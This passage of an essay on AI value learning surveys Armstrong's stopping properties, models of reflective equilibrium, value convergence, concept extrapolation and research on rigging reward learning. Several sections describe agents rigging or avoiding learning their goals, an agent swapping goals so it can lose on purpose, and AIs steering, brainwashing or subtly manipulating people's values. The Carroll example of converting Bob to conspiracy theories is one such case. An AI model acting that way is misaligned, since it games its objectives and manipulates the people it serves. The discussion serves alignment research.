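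Wei Dai's own objection was to staying too close to people's current values. Armstrong had begun to plan a way of combining each person's existing preferences into a utility function, using that person's meta-preferences to settle conflicts. Wei Dai worried that this assumed anti-realism. Suppose total hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so the best future has the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain. If Armstrong's method left only a small fraction of the universe's resources to people who accept this theory, most of the possible value would be lost. Many people also have meta-preferences that seem terrible, and a method that relies on them could make their mistakes permanent before anyone knows how to do philosophy well.

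Armstrong replied that he was looking for an adequate result, not an optimal one, which he doubts exists. He was willing to build in some realist assumptions because he expected them to shift the result only slightly, from one adequate outcome to another. He would give less weight to meta-preferences held confidently but in ignorance. He would defer to a particular account of morality if someone had compelling reasons to follow it.

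This is reasonable if many different futures are nearly as good as the best one. It does not answer Wei Dai's worry that present standards are mistaken, because Armstrong would judge adequacy by roughly those standards. Wei Dai's alternative was a small hope that people would find a method for philosophy that seems clearly right to most sophisticated thinkers, as happened with mathematics and science. But agreement among sophisticated thinkers is another local stopping criterion. It may be a good one, though someone would have to show that it reflects the truth rather than a shared error.

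Fixing values too early is a practical danger. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any task as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions of years. An institution could store its original values without copying errors and, when it faced a difficult decision, consult a fresh copy of an AI that still held them. An extremely cautious institution might forbid any reasoning that could change its values, and so end progress in philosophy.

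The same report discusses the possibility that every institution that takes philosophy seriously would eventually reach similar conclusions, perhaps because moral realism is true. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue some questions could keep their original values. Wei Dai would see this as a reason not to lock in values, but someone who distrusts those conclusions could see it as a reason to do so.

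### Which kind of reflection?

People who reject moral facts can still hope that a wiser version of themselves would correct their mistakes, but they have to say which version is wiser. Their present ideas about good reflection are an unreliable guide, because those ideas conflict with one another and may be mistaken. Leaving the choice to the wiser version is circular, because any process that turns someone into a contented lotus-eater also produces a person who approves of it. Knowing more facts would expose some errors, such as valuing a medicine that doesn't work, but it wouldn't settle how much weight to give simplicity when it conflicts with intuition.

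Formal models of reflective equilibrium make these choices explicit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, represent a topic as a set of sentences, some of which imply others. A simulated person has commitments C, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory T, a set of principles meant to explain the commitments. The person alternately revises the theory and the commitments to raise the score

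Z = α_A × account + α_S × systematicity + α_F × faithfulness.

Account measures how well the theory fits the commitments, systematicity measures how much the theory implies relative to its number of principles, and faithfulness measures how far the current commitments preserve the ones the person began with. The weights on these three measures add up to 1. The process stops when neither the theory nor the commitments change on revision.

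Because of the faithfulness term, whether a person stops at a given state depends partly on where they started, so this stopping condition is not local in Armstrong's sense. But Beisbart and colleagues give faithfulness a weight of only 0.10 in their main examples, compared with 0.35 for account and 0.55 for systematicity.

Those examples use seven sentences. Sentence 1 implies that 3, 4 and 5 are true and 6 is false. Sentence 2 implies that 5, 6 and 7 are true and 4 is false.

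| Sentences the person accepts at the start | Principle at the end | What the person gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 1 | Nothing |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, 4, 5, 7 and the denial of 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1 or 2, depending on chance | 6 and 7, or 3 and 4 |

In the second row, reflection removes the contradiction between sentences 2 and 4, which is the kind of improvement that makes people want to reflect. In the last row, the starting commitments contain no contradiction, and a random choice decides whether the person ends up denying 4 or denying 6. Both end points get the same score, so the model gives no reason to regret either, though someone who cared about sentence 4 would probably disagree.

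Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls during the process. They also ran 500 simulations from random starting commitments, and 95 per cent ended at the highest score available. But which outcome scores highest depends on the weights. A larger weight on faithfulness, α_F, keeps people closer to their starting commitments. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method, the topic or the person should determine the weights. Armstrong's disagreement with Gloor is partly about how large α_F should be.

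A rival model gives a less encouraging picture of agreement. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulate ten people who each sort 32 cases using a rule made up of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. When a person's intuition about a case conflicts with the rule, they can change the typical case, change the limit, ignore the intuition or come back to the case later.

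Everyone in the model always reaches an equilibrium, but ten people who start with different rules reach close to ten different equilibria on average. Even people who start with the same rule often diverge, and they diverge more when they have more intuitions, because each conflict is another chance to change the rule in a different way. They agree well only when they also share things like the order in which they consider cases, their habits for resolving conflicts and their views on which features matter most.

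The simulated people never talk to one another, whereas Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that real communities probably reach agreement partly by talking. That would make agreement easier to explain, but not necessarily more trustworthy, because people can also talk one another into errors.

We can't infer from these results how human reflection would turn out. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024) tested four variants of the model by Beisbart and colleagues under many conditions and found that their behaviour depends too heavily on the details of each simulation to support general conclusions about how well they perform. Still, the models show that a person can follow the method correctly and reach an end point that depends on chance or on the order of cases. Advocates of reflective equilibrium therefore can't assume that each person has a single set of values to find.

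### Would people's values converge?

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that different people would reach the same values even under good conditions. People already agree that health, wealth and freedom are valuable, but these help with almost any goal. As technology lets people pursue more specific goals, the agreement may break down. One person may think a good life has as much pleasure as possible, and another that it is one in which people get what they want. Both now want to cure diseases. With far more power, the first might create uniform bliss with hardly any desires left, and the second might consider that almost worthless.

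They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start together and walk ten metres in any direction are still close, but this is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by five degrees, they are less than a metre apart after ten metres and about fourteen kilometres apart after a hundred miles. On this view, people agree today partly because they have not yet reflected very much.

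AI could help by removing factual errors and obvious mistakes in reasoning, and Forethought expects it to give people vastly more capacity to reflect. Each person might run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. Yet people could still choose different methods, or refuse to act on the results. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that years of ethical reflection would convince them to spend the money on strangers.

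If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, Armstrong's claim that end points depend little on starting values needs a qualification. When paths diverge, small differences at the start can lead to very different end points, but they may do so in ways that nobody intended or would endorse.

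## Can reflection be tied to where it began?

If accidents during reflection can decide where people's values end up, one response is to tie the process to its starting point. In *Values determined by “stopping” properties*, Armstrong lists three remedies for drift. Designers could penalise the process for moving far from the starting values, prevent any agent involved from steering it, or restrict the methods it may use. He says he will rely mostly on the first two.

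### Distance, steering and method

The penalty is the most direct remedy. Like the faithfulness term in Beisbart and colleagues' model, it keeps the stopping criterion from being purely local.

Preventing steering helps only when the process includes something with its own goals, such as an AI that interviews people about their values. Armstrong calls this a partial measure. It turns a process that heads for a target into a random walk, which can still end far from where it started.

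People often suggest restricting the methods, for example by forbidding an AI to coerce anyone or allowing it only relaxed conversation. Armstrong doubts this approach because someone would have to define "coercion" and "relaxed conversation" for the AI, and anyone who could do that would already be closer to solving the whole problem. He holds this suggestion to a stricter standard than the penalty, since he admits that nobody has properly defined the starting values either.

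His other, stronger doubt is that rules that work for people may not work for AI, because people can't easily change one another's core values by talking. Armstrong (2017), in *New circumstances, new values?*, asks whether there is anything wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone we disagree with. Most people would say no, partly because they assume not much can happen in ten minutes. An AI might be able to brainwash someone in that time.

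A toy model, not Armstrong's own, shows how much the penalty and the ban on steering might each achieve. It represents a person's values as a point on a line, starting at 0. Each revision moves the point one unit left or right. After each revision, the process has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping, so it lasts 10,000 revisions on average.

| Process | How each step works | Distance from the start at the end |
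|---|---|---|
| Steered | Right three times in four, an average push of 0.5 | 5,000 (mean) |
| Not steered | Left or right with equal chance | 100 (root mean square) |
| Not steered, with a pull | The point first loses 10 per cent of its distance from 0, then moves left or right with equal chance | 2.3 (root mean square) |

The steered point gains half a unit per step on average, or 5,000 units over 10,000 steps. Without steering, steps to the left and right mostly cancel. From position x, the point moves to x + 1 or x − 1, and the average of (x + 1)² and (x − 1)² is x² + 1. The mean squared distance therefore grows by 1 per step, reaching 10,000, and its square root is 100.

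The pull multiplies x by 0.9 before each step, so a mean squared distance of m becomes 0.81m + 1. It stops growing when m = 0.81m + 1, which gives m = 1/0.19, or about 5.3, and a root-mean-square distance of about 2.3.

If the process ran a hundred times longer, the steered point would end up 500,000 units away and the unsteered one 1,000, but an unsteered point with the pull would still be about 2.3 units away. The pull also limits steering, since a point that is both pushed and pulled hovers around 5, where the pull of 0.5 per step cancels the push. In this model, then, the penalty is the main thing keeping the point near 0. But the model assumes that everyone knows where 0 is and that the steering agent can't tamper with the pull.

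### Rigging and influence

To prevent steering, designers need to know what counts as steering. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. Such an agent has some reason to learn whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

They describe a learning process by P(R | h), the probability that the agent gives to each reward function R after a history h of actions and observations. The process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. In an unriggable process, that expectation is the same for every policy. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent learns its goal only by learning facts about the world:

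P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum covers every possible world μ. The history tells the agent which world it is probably in, and the world determines the goal.

In one example, a child asks one of their parents whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, while the doctor's gives 1.

| What the child knows about the parents | Can the child rig the answer? | Can the child influence it? |
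|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Yes | Yes |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes |
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | No | No |

In the middle case, asking either parent gives a 50 per cent chance of each career. But if the parents happen to disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask, rather than any fact about the world, determines the career.

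Suppose that the mother will say banker and the father doctor, and that asking the mother loses 1 point under both goals. Asking the mother is then worth 9 by the banker's goal and 0 by the doctor's, while asking the father is worth 10 and 1. Asking the father is better by both goals, yet the child asks the mother, because her answer leads to the banker's goal and 9 points, while the father's leads to the doctor's goal and 1 point. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent accept a certain loss by all of them, as the child does.

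Their main result connects the two properties. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, every unriggable process has the same expected reward function, and therefore the same best behaviour, as some uninfluenceable process defined over a large enough set of possible worlds.

An agent can still have a reason to manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the two goals so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

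An agent can also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained simulated agents on a small grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. When both parents would have said doctor, the agent learned not to ask. It stayed undecided and took the money. It valued this outcome at 4.9 points, but by the doctor's goal the outcome was worth −0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to ask what would have happened without the agent. If we tell an AI to maximise whatever reward someone writes on a note in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If we tell it to maximise what someone would have written had we never switched it on, forging a note achieves nothing. This method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but designers have to settle a great deal in advance because, according to Armstrong and colleagues, a process people can modify while it runs is almost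 certainly riggable. That makes Wei Dai's worry about locking in today's mistakes more pressing.

### Bacon, slimness and liposuction

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), Armstrong combines both remedies in a method for turning one person's contradictory values into a single reward function. Here he calls the result adequate if it is not disastrous by the person's current values and if each strong value has a strong effect on the result, unless the person's other values oppose that value.

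Each value has a weight, which is how strongly the person holds it, and an endorsement of each reward, which is how far the value counts for or against that reward. The AI multiplies the two, adds up the results for each reward, and uses the totals to combine the rewards.

Armstrong's example is someone who likes bacon and wants to stay slim. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for "I like eating bacon" and 0.6 for "I want to keep slim", and each value fully endorses its own reward. The person may also hold a third value, "I'm not worried about my weight", with a weight of 0.5 and an endorsement of −1 for slimness. This lowers the total for slimness from 0.6 to 0.1. These numbers are invented, but the method is his:

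| Bacon | Bacon reward | Slimness reward | Score with two values | Score with the third value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Once a week | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Every day | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The compromise wins when there are two values, but once the third is added, the person should eat bacon every day. If the third value had a weight of 0.8, the total for slimness would fall to 0 but not below, because not caring about being slim is different from wanting to be fat.

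Armstrong then adds free and harmless liposuction, which would let the person have both bacon and slimness, for a score of 1 with the original two values. The person has never thought about liposuction, and will oppose it if they first hear that "lazy people can cheat by" having it but favour it if they first hear that "efficient people can optimise by" having it. Because these two ways of asking give opposite answers, the person has no answer that coheres across every way of asking, which is what one reader of the post on stopping properties had suggested relying on.

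Armstrong's solution is to use the average weight the value would have in possible futures. He counts only futures in which the person forms an opinion without undue rigging or influence by the AI. The AI only has to estimate these futures, so they need not happen.

Suppose avoiding liposuction has a weight of 0.5 after the "lazy" description and 0 after the "efficient" one. Eating bacon once a week without liposuction scores 0.74 plus the average weight, so the person should avoid liposuction if that average exceeds 0.26. If half of the permitted futures contain each description, the average is 0.25 and the AI recommends liposuction. If 60 per cent contain the "lazy" one, the average is 0.30 and the AI recommends against liposuction. The result depends on which futures count as unrigged, and Armstrong says the definition of "unrigged" is vitally important and still unfinished.

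The AI can also start steering the person again after it has done its calculation. It pursues the average of the opinions the person might hold across possible futures, but the person will live in only one of those futures and may hold a more extreme view. If the person wants to agree with the AI's account of their values, the AI has a reason to nudge them towards it.

### Questions too short to persuade

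Armstrong developed the method into a research agenda in 2019. He gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a safe AI.

The agenda starts from partial preferences. These are judgements within a person's mental model of the world that compare situations differing in one respect, such as "I wish I was rich (rather than poor)". They exist in thought and not only in behaviour, so the theorem that behaviour can't reveal preferences doesn't apply to them. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these thoughts as preferences is a normative assumption.

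People have only a few such thoughts at any moment, so the AI works out what they would think in "reasonable" hypothetical situations, mainly in response to questions too short to sway them. It ignores what someone would say only after drugs, brain surgery or a long campaign of persuasion. It can ask about strange worlds, such as one in which plants are conscious, but gives the answers less weight. It then groups similar preferences, adjusts their weights according to the person's meta-preferences, and combines them into a utility function.

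In CEV, an idealised version of the person, who knows more and thinks faster, overrules the present one. In Armstrong's agenda, what the idealised version would want matters only to the extent that the present person has a meta-preference for following it. An evil person will therefore get an evil utility function, even though the method removes preferences that rest on factual errors.

The agenda does not eliminate steering either. Armstrong expects many people to reject an account of their values simply because a machine gave it. He suggests that if the account seemed safe, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered the manipulation would rebel even more.

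Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong contributor, was sympathetic to the project but thought it had too many parts designed by hand. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, he compared it to early image recognition, where researchers spent years designing features that made sense to humans before larger models with more computing power and almost no such features did better. He also compared it to designing a dam, where engineers learn how water, steel and concrete behave before they draw the plans. He thought nobody yet knew much about the materials of value learning.

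Like Wei Dai, Steiner distrusts the use of meta-preferences. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI followed them, so he trusts the AI less with each further level of such reasoning. This is a serious problem for Armstrong's method, which relies heavily on meta-preferences. Armstrong argues that strong ordinary preferences, such as not wanting everyone to die, also enter the calculation and weigh against disasters. That should help with disasters people can recognise, but less with gradual losses.

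A commenter replied to Steiner that machine learning already needs systems that generalise well, and that better generalisation might solve most of the problem. Steiner answered that predicting more human answers of a familiar kind differs from extending human values to unfamiliar situations. People would still have to supply the information that makes one extension better than another.

### Where is the start?

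All these methods need some account of the values a person starts with. Short questions are less manipulative than long conversations, but even one sentence can influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe classic experiments in which people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, though both rates describe the same odds.

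Armstrong hopes rough comparisons will be enough. An AI that wants only paperclips is very far from human values, one that wants only money is quite far, and a world of recognisably human people doing recognisably human things is much closer. One reader objected that choosing the dimensions of value and the measure of distance arbitrarily will give arbitrary results.

Rough comparisons can rule out paperclips, but they can't provide the pull in the toy model, which needs a location to pull towards. If the designers misplace the start by 50 units, the pull keeps the process about 50 units from the true start. If they misplace it by more than 100, they would do better with no pull. A rough comparison might also fail to rule out the lotus-eaters, since they are recognisably human and so is enjoying oneself.

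A person's initial preferences can be the wrong ones to tie reflection to, even if we know them perfectly. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine an AI that can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values each exposure at −100 points, but exposure would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values it at +100. An AI that maximises his total satisfaction, judged at each moment by his preferences at that moment, converts him because the later gains soon outweigh the first loss. An AI tied to his initial preferences leaves him alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, an AI following the same rule keeps him one and draws him back in if he recovers.

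Their other example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate being one. An AI tied to his initial preferences encourages him to write and keeps him writing, however miserable he is.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose actions can change what people want. One judges the AI by the preferences people would have developed without it, an idea close to Armstrong's unrigged futures. This allows natural change, but it gives up the AI's help in improving people's preferences further, and it still doesn't solve the poet's problem. The most cautious objective lets the AI act only if every possible version of the person likes the result at least as much as inaction, and in Bob's case only inaction meets that test.

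They find that all eight either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They still hope for AI systems that make acceptable trade-offs, since people manage to help one another without a theory of whose preferences count. Armstrong similarly aims for an adequate result, which seems more reasonable given these findings than searching for the single correct starting point.

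### Extending values to a changed world

By 2022 Armstrong was working at the company Aligned AI on concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where its old definition no longer works. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. Doctors once defined it as the heart stopping, which worked because permanent unconsciousness and decay always followed. Surgeons can now stop a heart and restart it, so a police AI using the old definition would arrest them for killing their patients.

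Concept extrapolation means finding a new definition that preserves as much of the old meaning as possible. It offers a different way to tie values to their starting point. The AI works out what a value people already hold should mean now that the world has changed, and does not need to simulate centuries of reflection.

In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, Armstrong describes an AI that learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. Later it sees smiling people with "sad" written on them. Its reward could depend on the faces or on the words, so it should generate both possible rewards. It can then ask a human which is right, or combine the two cautiously, for example by adding their logarithms, so that plenty of one cannot make up for having none of the other. Armstrong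 calls asking a human a stopgap for current systems. He thinks the harder part is making sure the right extrapolation is among the candidates.

Armstrong's favourite historical example is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which went far beyond what the original writers intended but kept a clear connection to what they wrote. This partly answers Gloor's objection, because a link to the starting values need not preserve the starting prejudices. But the example is a success by modern standards, and Armstrong admits that any judgement of what counts as good extrapolation is based on our values and has to be extrapolated too.

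In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues tested the idea in a simple video game. They trained agents on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places and gave no further rewards.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, choosing randomly among three rightward moves | 55.5% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% |
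| Concept extrapolation, pursuing both possible goals | 65.4% |
| Concept extrapolation, after a human picks the right goal | 71.7% |

The standard agent had learned to go right, and collected coins only when they were in its way. The new method, a proprietary algorithm, produced two candidate goals, "go right" and "get the coin", and a human only had to choose between two pictures. This is good evidence that an AI can notice an ambiguity in its goal and act sensibly on it, but weaker evidence about human values, because the researchers knew the coin was the right answer.

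More recent work gives the starting point less authority. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how AI changes people's preferences over time, so that the changes remain coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. This test examines the path, so it is not local, but it leaves open whether the earlier or the later person's endorsement counts.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that anchoring people to their current values may prevent the experiences through which values often change. It cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that people whose values change should base their choices on a weighted combination of their past, present and future values. Under this rule, the starting values always keep some influence but have no veto, and someone has to choose the weights.
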